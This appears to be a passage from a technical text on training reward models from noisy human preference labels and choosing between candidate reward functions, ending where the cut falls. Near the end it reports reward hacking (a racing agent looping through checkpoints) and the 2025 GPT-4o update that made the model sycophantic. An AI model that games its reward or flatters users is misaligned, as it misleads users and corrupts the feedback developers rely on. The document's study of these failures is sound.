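To estimate a rater's weight, a developer needs many labels from that rater and a record of who gave each one. Many preference data sets have neither, only one anonymous label per comparison. If the running example had kept only R2's labels, F would match all ten and G only six, and nothing in the data would show that other raters had answered differently. If it had kept only R3's labels, G would match all ten. With such data, a developer can still change the loss, the penalty that training is meant to minimise, so that wrong labels do less damage. Every such change relies on an assumption about raters' errors in place of the missing information about the raters.

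### A fixed error rate

Christiano and colleagues built errors into the choice model itself in 2017. Their assumption that a rater answers at random 10% of the time changes the Bradley–Terry formula to

P(A preferred to B) = 0.9 × σ(d) + 0.1 × ½

where d is the difference in reward and σ is the logistic function. In the ordinary model, the chance of a wrong label shrinks towards zero as d grows. Christiano and colleagues argued that people have a constant chance of making an error, even when the difference is extreme.

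Suppose the reward model scores A 10 points above B, but a label marks B as better. The ordinary penalty is 10. With the new formula it is about 3, the maximum for any label. A single careless click therefore can't erase a large score difference that many other labels support.

Assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time gives the Crowd-BT formula with q, the probability that a rater reports the true preference, set to 0.95 for everyone. This works without rater identities, but the developer has to choose the 10% in advance.

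### Correcting the loss

Robust DPO, a 2024 version of direct preference optimisation, changes the penalties so that the effect of random errors cancels out on average. If L(A) is the ordinary penalty for a label favouring A and L(B) the penalty for one favouring B, a label favouring A gets the corrected penalty

[(1 − η) × L(A) − η × L(B)] / (1 − 2η)

A label favouring B gets the same formula with L(A) and L(B) swapped. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general form with a separate error rate for each direction. It proves that the average is right whenever the error rates are right and add up to less than 1. If the two rates are equal, η must be below one half.

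As a check, suppose A is the right answer, the model gives A a probability of 73%, and η is 0.16:

| Label | How often | Ordinary penalty | Corrected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| B | 16% | 1.31 | 1.55 |
| Average | | 0.47 | 0.31 |

The corrected average is 0.31, exactly the penalty for an error-free label.

A correct average is less helpful when there are few labels. The correction widens the gap between the two penalties from 1 to 1.47, so random errors add about 2.2 times as much variance as before. At an error rate of 40%, they would add 25 times as much. The corrected penalty also has no lower limit: when the label favours A, it keeps falling, even below zero, as the model raises A's reward. A network that can memorise one label per comparison can therefore keep lowering its loss by exaggerating every difference in reward, including those where the label is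 wrong.

The developer also needs to know η. If their estimate is too low, some of the noise remains. If it is too high, the method corrects for more errors than the labels contain, and training can push rewards apart without limit even when labels are plentiful.

### A loss that doesn't need the error rate

Muslimani and colleagues avoid the need for η with Soft-TAC, a smooth version of their trajectory alignment coefficient that can train a reward model. The penalty for one label is

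1 − y × tanh(α × d)

where y is 1 if the label favours A and −1 if it favours B. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, and α sets its steepness.

For any pair, the penalties for the two possible labels add up to 2. A loss with a constant sum like this is called symmetric. If L is the penalty for the right label, the average penalty with errors is

(1 − η) × L + η × (2 − L) = (1 − 2η) × L + 2η

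If the penalties for the two possible labels always add up to the same number, labelling errors at a constant rate below one half only shrink the average penalty and add a constant, so the same reward function still has the lowest average. The ordinary logistic penalties don't meet this condition, because they add up to 1.39 when the two options' rewards differ by 0 and 3.10 when they differ by 3.

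The methods differ in how they respond to a label that contradicts the current reward model. The table shows how strongly one such label pulls on the reward difference, calculated as the slope of the penalty:

| Loss | Model favours the other answer by 1 | By 3 | By 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 0.73 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| With 10% random answers | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.001 |
| Corrected, η = 0.16 | 0.97 | 1.19 | 1.24 |
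| Soft-TAC, α = 1 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The corrected loss gives a suspicious label more influence on training and relies on other labels to cancel it out, whereas Soft-TAC gives it almost none. Discounting the label helps when it is wrong, but if the network is confidently wrong early in training, Soft-TAC will also discount the labels that could correct the network.

### The conditions of the Soft-TAC theorem

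Muslimani and colleagues prove that Soft-TAC has the same best solution with or without errors, even when the error rate varies between comparisons. The theorem has four conditions:

- The error rate is below one half on every comparison.
- At least one of the reward functions that training can produce fits every error-free label.
- The steepness α is infinitely large, so that the loss simply counts mismatched labels.
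- The average is over the whole population of possible labels, not a finite sample.

The second condition matters because each comparison counts in proportion to 1 − 2η, where η is its own error rate. Suppose three close pairs each have an error rate of 40% and one easy pair has an error rate of 5%. The close pairs count 0.2 each, or 0.6 together, and the easy pair counts 0.9. If no available reward function fits all four pairs, the choice may be between one that gets only the easy pair wrong and one that gets the three close pairs wrong. Training would select the first with error-free labels, but the second with noisy labels. If some reward function fits all four pairs, training would select it in both cases.

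Real preference data can break every one of these conditions. Raters can be wrong more than half the time, as they were about one model's answers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. Soft-TAC would then learn the wrong answer on those comparisons. A reward model with only a few features may be unable to fit all the right labels. The gradient of an infinitely steep loss is zero almost everywhere, so α has to be finite in practice. With one label per comparison, a large network can memorise the errors under any of these losses.

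Differences in taste also violate the second condition. If 60% of people always prefer X and 40% always prefer Y, no reward function can fit all the labels. The average Soft-TAC penalty is then 1 − 0.2 × tanh(α × d), so minimising it pushes X's reward above Y's without limit. Training with Soft-TAC therefore gives the same result as if everyone preferred X, whereas the ordinary loss would preserve the 60–40 split in the model's predictions.

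The results with human labels are modest. Spacecraft trained with Soft-TAC on 148 comparisons by one person landed on the pad 70% of the time, compared with 50% for those trained with the ordinary loss, but chance could explain the gap (p = 0.29). Two simulated robot tasks used labels derived from the ratings of six or seven people. Soft-TAC did somewhat better on one (p = 0.055) and about the same on the other (p = 0.40).

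The clearest gain came from a racing game, where cars trained with Soft-TAC averaged 271 seconds per lap, compared with 278 for the ordinary loss. But the researchers had labelled the 1,429 comparisons by lap time, so the labels contained no human error and the experiment doesn't test how well Soft-TAC handles raters' mistakes. Training could change only the weight on progress along the track, which alone could not fit every label. Under the ordinary loss, the labels that the weight could not fit cancelled out the others and it stopped at 0.5, while Soft-TAC ignored those labels and the weight reached 7. The experiment therefore shows that Soft-TAC can help when the reward function is too simple for the data, a case that the theorem excludes.

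### More errors on close pairs

Published figures support the earlier assumption that raters make more mistakes on close pairs. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) cites figures from an earlier data set of Reddit post summaries. Researchers agreed about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same model, and about 80% of the time when one came from a simpler model and the other from a person. If each comparison has a right answer, these figures imply error rates of about 23% and 11%. Agreement rose to about 95% after discussion, which suggests that many disagreements were oversights, although people may also give way to a persuasive colleague.

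The Bradley–Terry model predicts more errors on close pairs, so a developer who also corrects the loss for errors can easily count the same ones twice. Suppose raters follow the model exactly and A's reward is 1 higher than B's, so that A gets 73% of the labels. A correction with an error rate of η = 0.16 raises A's share to (0.73 − 0.16) / 0.68 = 84%, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 1.66. For a true difference of 3, the corrected share would be an impossible 117%, and training would increase the difference without limit. The η in a corrected loss should cover only errors that the model doesn't predict, such as careless clicks. An error rate calculated from agreement between raters is too high to use as η because it also includes the errors the model predicts.

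The developer also cannot work out a separate error rate for each comparison from the labels alone. If 70% of labels on a certain kind of comparison favour A, careful raters might also split 70–30, or they might all choose A while 30% of the recorded labels are wrong. To tell these apart, the developer needs a further assumption or some labels known to be right.

### Looking for labels that don't fit

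Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, assume that similar answers deserve similar rewards. Their method, SelectiveRM, uses optimal transport, a branch of mathematics about the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. It works on answers that people judged one at a time, as good or bad, rather than on pairs:

1. A language model converts each prompt and answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
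2. The algorithm calculates the cost of matching each human label with each of the reward model's predictions. The cost is the squared distance between the two texts plus a penalty if the label and the prediction disagree.
3. It finds the cheapest overall matching, but leaves a fixed share of the data unmatched.
4. The reward model trains on the matched labels, and the process repeats from step 2 with its new predictions.

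If someone labels an answer "bad" and the model scores all the similar answers highly, the label is hard for the model to fit and will probably be discarded. This is reasonable if the person clicked the wrong button. But one wrong digit can ruin an otherwise good answer, and then a correct label would be mistaken for an error.

The method needs to know what share of labels to leave out. The researchers estimated this with Cleanlab, a program that flags labels as suspicious when they conflict with the predictions of a trained classifier. They divided the number of flagged labels by the total for five public data sets:

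| Data set | Source of labels | Labels | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

These figures measure how often labels conflict with the classifier, not how often they are wrong, because nobody checked whether the flagged labels were errors. A label can conflict with the classifier because the answer is borderline, the rater has unusual taste, or the classifier is bad at the task. A classifier that guessed at random would contradict about half of the labels, which is close to the figure for SHP.

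HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two answers people preferred, but the method needs a separate judgement of each answer. When both answers are poor, the preferred one is still poor, so a classifier that sees one answer at a time may contradict an accurate comparison. Anthropic collected HH-RLHF, and the 25% error rate calculated earlier from the company's agreement figure is well below the method's 39%. The researchers say little about how they applied Cleanlab, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the method.

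Pan and colleagues tested SelectiveRM on the three data sets with few flagged labels. They treated the original labels as correct, flipped some in the training data, and measured how much of the variation in the unflipped test labels each reward model explained. With 20% of the labels flipped, SelectiveRM explained 31% of the variation on HelpSteer, compared with 9% for ordinary training. On UltraFeedback it explained 46%, hardly more than the best existing method. These tests show that SelectiveRM can work despite artificial flips, but real disagreement may be harder to separate from good data. On SHP, its rule would discard nearly half of the labels, some of which may be sincere minority views. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may also work less well when errors follow a systematic pattern that resembles correct labels.

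### Using a small set of clean labels

CleanRM, from an overlapping team, uses a small set of trusted labels instead. These could come from experts or from asking several people about the same answer. CleanRM also judges answers one at a time, and a small network predicts two error rates for each answer: the chance μ that people label it bad when it is good, and the chance ν that they label it good when it is bad. The method then converts each label r, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad, into an estimate of the right label:

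(r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

If both error rates are 0.16, a "good" label becomes 1.24 and a "bad" one becomes −0.24. Neither is a possible label, but for a truly good answer they average to the correct value, 0.84 × 1.24 + 0.16 × (−0.24) ≈ 1. CleanRM adjusts the predicted error rates until the corrected labels and their texts resemble the trusted set as closely as possible, as measured by optimal transport. It then trains the reward model with the corrected loss, using the estimated rates for each answer.

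The researchers set aside 5% of the training data as the trusted set and flipped labels in the rest, with a probability that depended on the answer. The table shows the share of variation in the test labels that each method explained:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Below 0% | 38% | 65% |
| Corrected loss, one error rate for all answers | 10% | 42% | 69% |
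| SelectiveRM | 29% | 46% | 77% |
| CleanRM | 34% | 48% | 80% |

Most of the improvement over ordinary training came from letting the error rate vary between answers. But the artificial errors also varied in this way, so the test favoured CleanRM. SelectiveRM did nearly as well without any trusted labels.

A comparison between two answers would need an error rate that depends on both answers, which the researchers leave to future work. It is also unclear what would count as a trusted label for a matter of taste. If experts supply the trusted labels, CleanRM may treat an ordinary user's different preference as an error and correct it towards the experts' view.

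### Filtering disagreement or keeping it

When a data set has several anonymous labels per comparison, the developer can keep only the comparisons on which the raters agreed. In the running example, this would leave only pairs 1 to 6, which cannot distinguish F from G. Filtering can also change verdicts. When Ghafouri and colleagues left out inconsistent raters, 18.6% of the verdicts on harm flipped.

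Gooding and Mansoor used the Reddit summaries to test how agreement among raters affects reward models. Some pairs had votes from 22 people, who might split 11–11 or all choose the same summary. They built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a balanced range, and one chosen at random. They trained a reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other comparisons chosen at random.

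The model trained on a range of agreement was the most accurate, and the one trained on the lowest agreement was clearly the worst. The researchers also compared the rewards with experts' ratings of news summaries, using Kendall's rank correlation:

| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
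| Range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Training reward models on comparisons with a range of agreement gave the best results for coherence and relevance, probably because unanimous comparisons mostly contain obvious differences, so a model learns little from them about subtler ones. For factual consistency, training on high-agreement comparisons was much better. Summarisers trained with the reward models scored highest for word overlap with reference summaries when the reward model had learned from the range of agreement.

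The study covers only one task, and its random set was similar to the balanced one, so a developer may get most of the benefit without filtering. The test comparisons were also a random sample, which favours training sets with a similar mixture of easy and hard pairs. A related study by Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared majority labels with all the labels but didn't test a filter.

Another option is to keep every comparison and use the votes to decide how far apart the rewards should be. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, do this with a margin m, calculated from n votes:

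m = |votes for A − n/2| / (n/2)

The margin m is 1 for a unanimous vote, 0.8 for nine votes against one and 0 for an even split. The penalty becomes −log σ(d − m), where d is the reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. At a reward difference of 1, the penalty for a unanimous comparison is 0.69 instead of 0.31, so training pushes the two rewards further apart. The penalty for an evenly split comparison does not change.

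Collecting ten human votes on every comparison would be expensive, so the researchers instead sampled ten judgements from the language model Llama-3 70B. They asked three people to estimate, for 150 test pairs, how many out of ten people would prefer each answer. On the 106 pairs where several answers could be right, the margin raised the correlation between the model's predictions and these estimates from 0.572 to 0.626. On the 44 pairs with a single right answer, the correlation hardly changed, from 0.802 to 0.799.

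The improvement is small for 106 pairs, and the correlation fell slightly on two of the six data sets. Repeated samples from one language model may vary less than real people, or in different ways. Even with human votes, a small margin would not show whether two answers were equally good or people strongly preferred opposite ones. In the running example, the six unanimous pairs would get a margin of 1 and the four split pairs a margin of one third, but the majority's choices would not change, so F and G would still be tied.

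## Choosing between candidate reward functions

Weighting the raters, correcting for errors and adding margins all left F and G tied. A developer can choose between finished candidates like these by scoring each one against the labels and checking whether chance could explain the difference. A good score is not enough, because training on a reward function that matches people's labels can still produce a system that nobody wants.

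### The trajectory alignment coefficient

Kendall's tau measures how similarly two lists rank the same items. For its simplest form, tau-a, we count the pairs that both lists put in the same order, subtract the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divide by the total number of pairs. The trajectory alignment coefficient of Muslimani and colleagues applies this idea to reward functions. It compares a person's ranking of some behaviours with their ranking by total reward, using tau-b, a version of tau that allows for ties:

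coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number that only the reward function ties, and Y is the number that only the person ties. Pairs that both tie are excluded. Any set of comparisons will do, so the person doesn't need to rank everything.

Without ties, the coefficient is (P − Q) / (P + Q), which is twice the concordance minus 1. In the driving example, the reward function with −50 for a crash matches five of the six pairs, so its coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. F and G each match the majority on eight of ten pairs, so both score 0.6.

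### How ties affect the score

Tying hard pairs can raise a candidate's coefficient. Suppose a third candidate, H, matches the majority on pairs 1 to 6 and gives both answers the same reward on pairs 7 to 10. Then P is 6, Q is 0 and X is 4, and the coefficient is 6 / √(10 × 6) = 0.77. This is well above the 0.6 of F and G, although H doesn't rank the answers in the last four pairs. Under tau-a, which divides by all ten pairs, all three candidates score 0.6. The difference matters when a developer compares a simple hand-written reward function, which may tie many pairs, with a neural network, which rarely ties any.

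Ties in the human labels lower the highest coefficient a candidate can reach. If a person ties 20% of the pairs and a candidate ties none, even a perfect match on the rest gives only √0.8 = 0.89. This makes coefficients hard to compare between raters. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026), eight people rated clips of simulated robots and chose how many grades to use. Their choices ranged from 4 to 12. If someone spread 100 clips evenly over 4 grades, 24% of all pairs would be tied, and a candidate without ties could reach at most 0.87. With 12 grades, the limit would be 0.96. Comparing two candidates is still fair if both are scored against the same labels and neither produces ties.

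### Equivalent reward functions

Two reward functions can look different but train the same behaviour, and a useful score should be the same for both. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, for runs that never end, multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding the same number to the reward at every step leaves the coefficient unchanged. When runs differ in length, however, adding a positive number at every step raises the totals of longer runs more, which can change how the runs are ranked.

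They also examine potential-based shaping, which developers use to speed up training by rewarding progress along the way. It assigns a number Φ, the potential, to each state of the environment and changes the reward for a step to

r′ = r + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where γ, the discount factor, sets how much less later rewards count. Over an endless run, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except for the first. The total therefore changes only by −Φ(first state). If two runs start in the same state, both totals fall by the same amount and their order stays the same.

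Shaping can reverse the ranking of runs that start in different places. Suppose the potential is 3 in the hall and 0 in the kitchen, and that a run starting in the hall earns 5 in total while one starting in the kitchen earns 4. After shaping, the totals are 2 and 4, so the kitchen run ranks higher, although both reward functions have the same best behaviour. Short clips need even more care, because the potential of the last state also affects their totals.

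The same reasoning applies to chatbots. Adding 3 points to every answer to one question cannot change which of those answers is best, but it can change how they rank against answers to other questions. Each comparison should therefore contain two answers to the same question.

### Scoring F and G without each rater

The majority's labels don't show how much the scores of F and G depend on individual raters. The table shows the coefficients when the developer uses only some of the raters' labels and counts each label separately.

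| Labels | F | G | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three raters | 0.6 | 0.6 | Tie |
| R1 only | 0.6 | 0.6 | Tie |
| R2 only | 1.0 | 0.2 | F |
| R3 only | 0.2 | 1.0 | G |
| Without R1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Tie |
| Without R2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | G |
| Without R3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | F |

The developer would have chosen G by a wide margin if R2 had been absent, and F if R3 had been absent.

The jackknife is a common way to estimate a standard error from such recalculations. The gap between F and G is 0 without R1, −0.4 without R2 and 0.4 without R3, so the standard error is √(⅔ × (0² + 0.4² + 0.4²)) = 0.46. Three raters give only a crude estimate, but it is larger than either gap in the last two rows. The bootstrap described earlier resampled comparisons and treated the raters as fixed, so it could not reveal the uncertainty that comes from the choice of raters.

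The thirty labels therefore cannot support a choice between F and G. Removing a rater is only a test and doesn't show that the rater's labels are bad. If the winner changes, the developer has to find out why that rater judged differently.

### How many comparisons a choice needs

Pairs that both candidates rank the same way do not help to choose between them, because each label adds a match to both scores or to neither. The developer can use a sign test, which ignores those pairs and counts how many of the remaining labels match each candidate. If the two candidates are equally good, each should match about half of those labels.

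Suppose two candidates differ on 20% of pairs, and the better one is right on three quarters of those. Its true concordance is then 10 percentage points higher. The developer accepts a 5% risk of declaring a winner when the candidates are equally good, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size. A standard approximation for the number of differing pairs is

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

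where p is the probability that a label on a differing pair sides with the better candidate. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

With error-free labels, p is 0.75 and n is about 29. Only one pair in five differs, so a random sample would need about 145 comparisons. Rater errors pull p towards one half, which shrinks the gap the developer is trying to detect:

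| Error rate on differing pairs | Labels for the better candidate | Differing pairs needed | Comparisons, if drawn at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 29 | 145 |
| 0.16 | 67% | 65 | 325 |
| 0.25 | 63% | 123 | 615 |
| One third | 58% | 280 | 1,400 |

The number of labels needed depends on the error rate for pairs that the candidate reward functions rank differently, which is probably higher than the average. A developer who assumes an error rate of 0.16 when the true rate is one third would collect less than a quarter of the labels needed.

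F and G differ on only four pairs. Even if every label on those pairs had favoured F, the developer could not have ruled out chance at the 5% level, because a fair coin gives four identical results one time in eight. The twelve labels on these pairs don't count as twelve independent tests, since three people judged each pair.

For a fixed number of labels, covering more pairs is usually better than asking more people about each one. At an error rate of 0.16, a majority of three raters is wrong about 7% of the time if their errors are independent. The developer would then need about 40 differing pairs, or 120 labels, compared with 65 labels at one per pair. Some pairs still need a second and third rater so that the developer can measure the error rate.

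### Finding informative pairs

The developer can find differing pairs by having both candidates score a large pool of unlabelled pairs, then send raters only the pairs that the candidates rank in opposite order. In the example above, this reduces the number of comparisons from 325 to 65. The result shows only which candidate is better, because neither candidate's agreement with raters on these pairs reflects its overall concordance.

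If the candidates differ mainly on pairs of nearly equal quality, most of the human labels will be close to random. The developer can favour pairs where at least one candidate assigns a large difference in reward, which are also the pairs where a wrong ranking is likely to matter most. This slightly changes what is measured, from how often a candidate is right to how often it is right when the candidates strongly disagree.

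The pool of clips also has to show varied behaviour. Muslimani and colleagues recommend taking clips from systems partly trained with different reward functions, so that the clips show several kinds of success and failure. Clips that cover only a small part of what a system can do may not reveal mistakes elsewhere.

In a simple grid game, they also tested how many behaviours one needs to rank. They calculated the coefficient for 54 reward functions from small sets of runs and compared the resulting order with the one from 1,200 runs:

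| Runs ranked | Average correlation with the order from 1,200 runs |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 0.83 |
| 25 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.98 |
| 500 | 0.99 |

The correlation is a Kendall's tau, so 0.83 means that 12 runs put roughly 91% of the pairs of reward functions in the same order as 1,200 runs did. That is encouraging, but a full ranking of 12 runs contains 66 comparisons, and the ranking came from the game's score, so it had no human error. Many of the reward functions were also very different. Choosing between two good candidates with human labels would take more data.

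### Tests with practitioners

Muslimani and colleagues used the same game to test whether the coefficient helps people choose. An agent on a 4 × 4 grid had to find food, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. Eleven people with experience in reinforcement learning saw two reward functions at a time, each consisting of four numbers, along with an expert's ranking of 12 runs. They had to pick the reward function that best matched the ranking. Each person did this under three conditions:

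| Information shown | Picked the reward function that trained better agents |
|---|---|
| Reward functions and expert's ranking | 65% |
| The same, plus the coefficient | 93% |
| The same, plus the coefficient and a chart of the rankings | 95% |

Choosing between reward functions from their numbers alone was hard. In one pair, the functions differed only in their second number, which was 0 or 1.5. Agents trained with 0 avoided hunger for about 32 of 200 steps on average, while those trained with 1.5 avoided it for about one. Three participants still made no mistakes without the coefficient.

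However, the researchers based the "expert" ranking on the number of steps without hunger in each run, not on a person's judgement. They used the same measure to decide which reward function had trained better agents. The study therefore shows that the coefficient helps people use correct labels, but it doesn't show what happens when the labels are noisy. Producing the ranking also took time, which the researchers left out when they compared how long the participants needed.

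In the later spacecraft study, Muslimani and colleagues did use human judgements, with one of the researchers acting as the expert. All eleven participants could see the total reward that their current weights gave to each clip, and six of them also saw the coefficient. Spacecraft trained on the six people's final reward functions touched down on the landing pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other five.

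The result is less certain than the gap suggests. The standard error for the group of five was also 20 percentage points, which almost certainly means that one person's spacecraft succeeded nearly every time and the other four people's almost never did. The p-value of 0.042 came from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08. All the labels came from one person, so the study could not test disagreement between raters. Still, it provides stronger evidence than the grid game that a better fit to human labels can lead to better behaviour.

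### Too few labels in Gran Turismo

In the racing project, Ma and colleagues worked in four rounds. In each round, a language model wrote ten reward functions, and the researchers used the coefficient to select five. They trained a driver on each one for a fifth of the usual time. GPT-4.1, which can interpret images, then compared every pair of drivers, adding ten labels to the stored set. A person commented on the best driver, and the language model used the comments in the next round.

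After the experiments, the researchers pooled the 400 labels from all their runs. They drew samples of different sizes, calculated each reward function's coefficient from the sample, and checked whether the coefficient predicted which of two trained drivers GPT-4.1 preferred. The predictions were comfortably better than guessing only once the samples reached about 100 labels. A single run had collected only 30 by its last selection, so Ma and colleagues conclude that the filter probably helped little. More than 100 labels may be needed, because the 400 labels used to test the predictions included those in each sample.

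The method still produced good drivers. Three of its ten runs ended with a driver that had a better average finishing position than GT Sophy, Sony's champion-level system, compared with one run in ten when each round used only one reward function. Because the filter had so few labels, any benefit probably came mostly from training several drivers and comparing how they raced.

The researchers also checked GPT-4.1's labels against those of ten people who knew the game. These people agreed with each other 78.5% of the time and with GPT-4.1 74.1% of the time. When GPT-4.1 had only the video, which is what the people judged from, its agreement with them fell to 63.0%. A developer who replaces raters with a model should therefore check the model as it will be used, with the same information.

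### Checking the raters before choosing a judge

When several people rank the same items, Kendall's W measures how well they agree. We add up the ranks that each item received and see how much the totals vary:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of raters, n is the number of items, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each item's total and the average total. W is 1 if everyone gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings cancel out so that every item has the same total. When people rank at random, W averages 1/m, or 0.25 for four raters.

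Gan, Mooney and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards*, used W in a task similar to choosing a reward function. They wanted an automatic judge to score short reports that language models had written about charts, so they wrote three sets of instructions for it, called easy, moderate and harsh. For each version, they selected five reports ranging from its lowest score to its highest, and four people with experience in data analysis compared them in pairs. The researchers checked that the four people agreed reasonably well, then chose the version whose rankings were closest to the human rankings.

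| Judge | Kendall's tau with people, first data set | Kendall's W among people | Kendall's tau with people, second data set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Moderate | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Harsh | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

It was sensible to check first whether the raters agreed with each other, because matching the judgements of a group that disagrees means little. But their agreement was weaker than the values of W suggest. For four raters, a W of 0.51 corresponds to an average correlation of only 0.35 between pairs of raters, and a W of 0.64 corresponds to 0.52.

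The harsh judge's lead is also small. Five reports form ten pairs, so four people provide 40 judgements to compare with each judge's. If there were no ties, a tau of 0.55 means that the harsh judge matched 31 of them on the first data set, compared with 29 for the moderate judge and 28 for the easy one. Each judge also faced a different set of five reports, so the harsh one may have had an easier set. The harsh judge came first on both data sets, so luck is a less likely explanation, but this is still little evidence for choosing the judge that scored all the later experiments.

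### The best of many candidates

The candidate that scores highest among many usually looks better than it is. Suppose 20 candidates would each match 80% of labels in the long run, and the developer tests each one on 50 labels. Chance will push some scores up and others down. If the scores vary independently, the highest will be about 90% on average, although the winner is no better than the rest and will average 80% on new labels.

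More labels shrink the effect. With 500 labels per candidate, the best of the 20 would average about 83%. When similar candidates are scored on the same labels, they also match or miss the same ones. Their scores therefore vary together, and the winner's advantage is smaller than these figures suggest.

Significance tests have the same weakness. If a developer tests 19 equally good rivals against the current reward function at the 5% level, each has a 2.5% chance of appearing significantly better. If the tests are independent, there is a 38% chance that at least one rival will appear significantly better. Dividing the 5% by 19 corrects for this, but it raises the number of differing pairs in the earlier calculation from 29 to about 56, even with error-free labels.

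Repeatedly adjusting one reward function also tests many candidates. In the spacecraft study, participants who saw the coefficient could keep adjusting their weights until it was high on their 15 pairs of clips. Even without this selection, a perfect score on 15 pairs would be compatible with a true match rate of only 82%. The researchers judged the final reward functions by how often the trained spacecraft landed on the pad, rather than by the coefficient.

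The usual remedy is for the developer to choose a candidate using one set of comparisons, then test it on another set held out until the choice is final. If the result is disappointing and the developer tests another candidate on the same held-out comparisons, those comparisons gradually become part of the selection too.

### Good scores and bad behaviour

A candidate reward function can pass a fair test on new comparisons and still train bad behaviour, as the reward model for the spinning robot arm did. People label only the behaviours they see, but reinforcement learning searches for whatever behaviour earns the most reward, and that behaviour may not have appeared in any comparison.

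Suppose a racing game gives 50 points for finishing and 1 point for passing each of ten checkpoints. A driver who finishes earns 60, one who crashes halfway earns 5, and one who never starts earns 0. This reward function ranks all three runs correctly, so its coefficient is 1. But a driver who keeps circling back through the same checkpoints until they have made 200 passes earns 200 points without finishing. If the comparisons don't include a run like this, collecting more labels for them won't reveal the problem.

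*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes this looping as an example of small rewards that add up in ways the designer did not foresee. Another example is a traffic system rewarded for high average speed. Its cars could block the ramps onto a motorway, which would keep the traffic already there moving quickly.

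Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose collecting labels where such failures appear. Their method works in rounds:

1. Train a system on the current reward function.
2. Pair its runs with runs from a reference system, such as an older version or one that follows simple rules.
3. Ask for preferences between the two.
4. Learn a correction to the reward function from the labels, and start again.

When the original reward function ranks a pair wrongly, the method tends to lower the reward for the worse run rather than raise it for the better one. This suits the racing example, where the finishing driver's 60 points are reasonable but the looping driver's 200 are too many. The paper reports that the method needs far fewer preferences than learning a reward function from scratch, but a program generated the labels in the experiments.

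A developer can use the same kind of comparison to choose between finished reward functions. The developer can briefly train one system on each of two candidates, then ask people to compare the systems' behaviour with each other and with that of a trusted older version. This takes more work than scoring stored clips, but it tests what behaviour each reward function encourages. A short run may still miss problems that appear only with more training.

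### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into a problem of this kind when it released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

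The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial individually, but together they may have caused the sycophancy. It believes the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Changes that are harmless separately can reverse a ranking when combined. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 2 points and a flattering one 1, while the users' signal gives them 0 and 3. Two proposed changes would each make the users' signal 15% of the total. With either change alone, the honest answer wins by 1.70 to 1.30, so a developer who tested them separately would see the right ranking both times. With both changes, the users' signal makes up 30% of the total, and the flattering answer wins by 1.60 to 1.40.

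OpenAI also tested the updated model before release. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some testers found the model slightly "off". They were checking tone and style and had not been explicitly told to check for sycophancy. But the model did well in A/B tests, in which different groups of users try different versions, and OpenAI decided to launch it because of these results.

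Those A/B tests could not provide an independent check. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures it uses in such tests, and it had trained the updated model partly on the same kind of rating. If users reward flattery in the moment, a more flattering model will score higher in both training and testing, however large the test. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

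The testers noticed something that the ratings did not measure, so their doubts should not be discounted just because they were few and the users numbered in the thousands. OpenAI used such informal reviews, which it called "vibe checks", to catch problems that automatic evaluations and A/B tests might miss. A good A/B result was therefore a weak reason to dismiss the testers' doubts.

### A procedure for making the choice

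The developer of the running example could proceed as follows:

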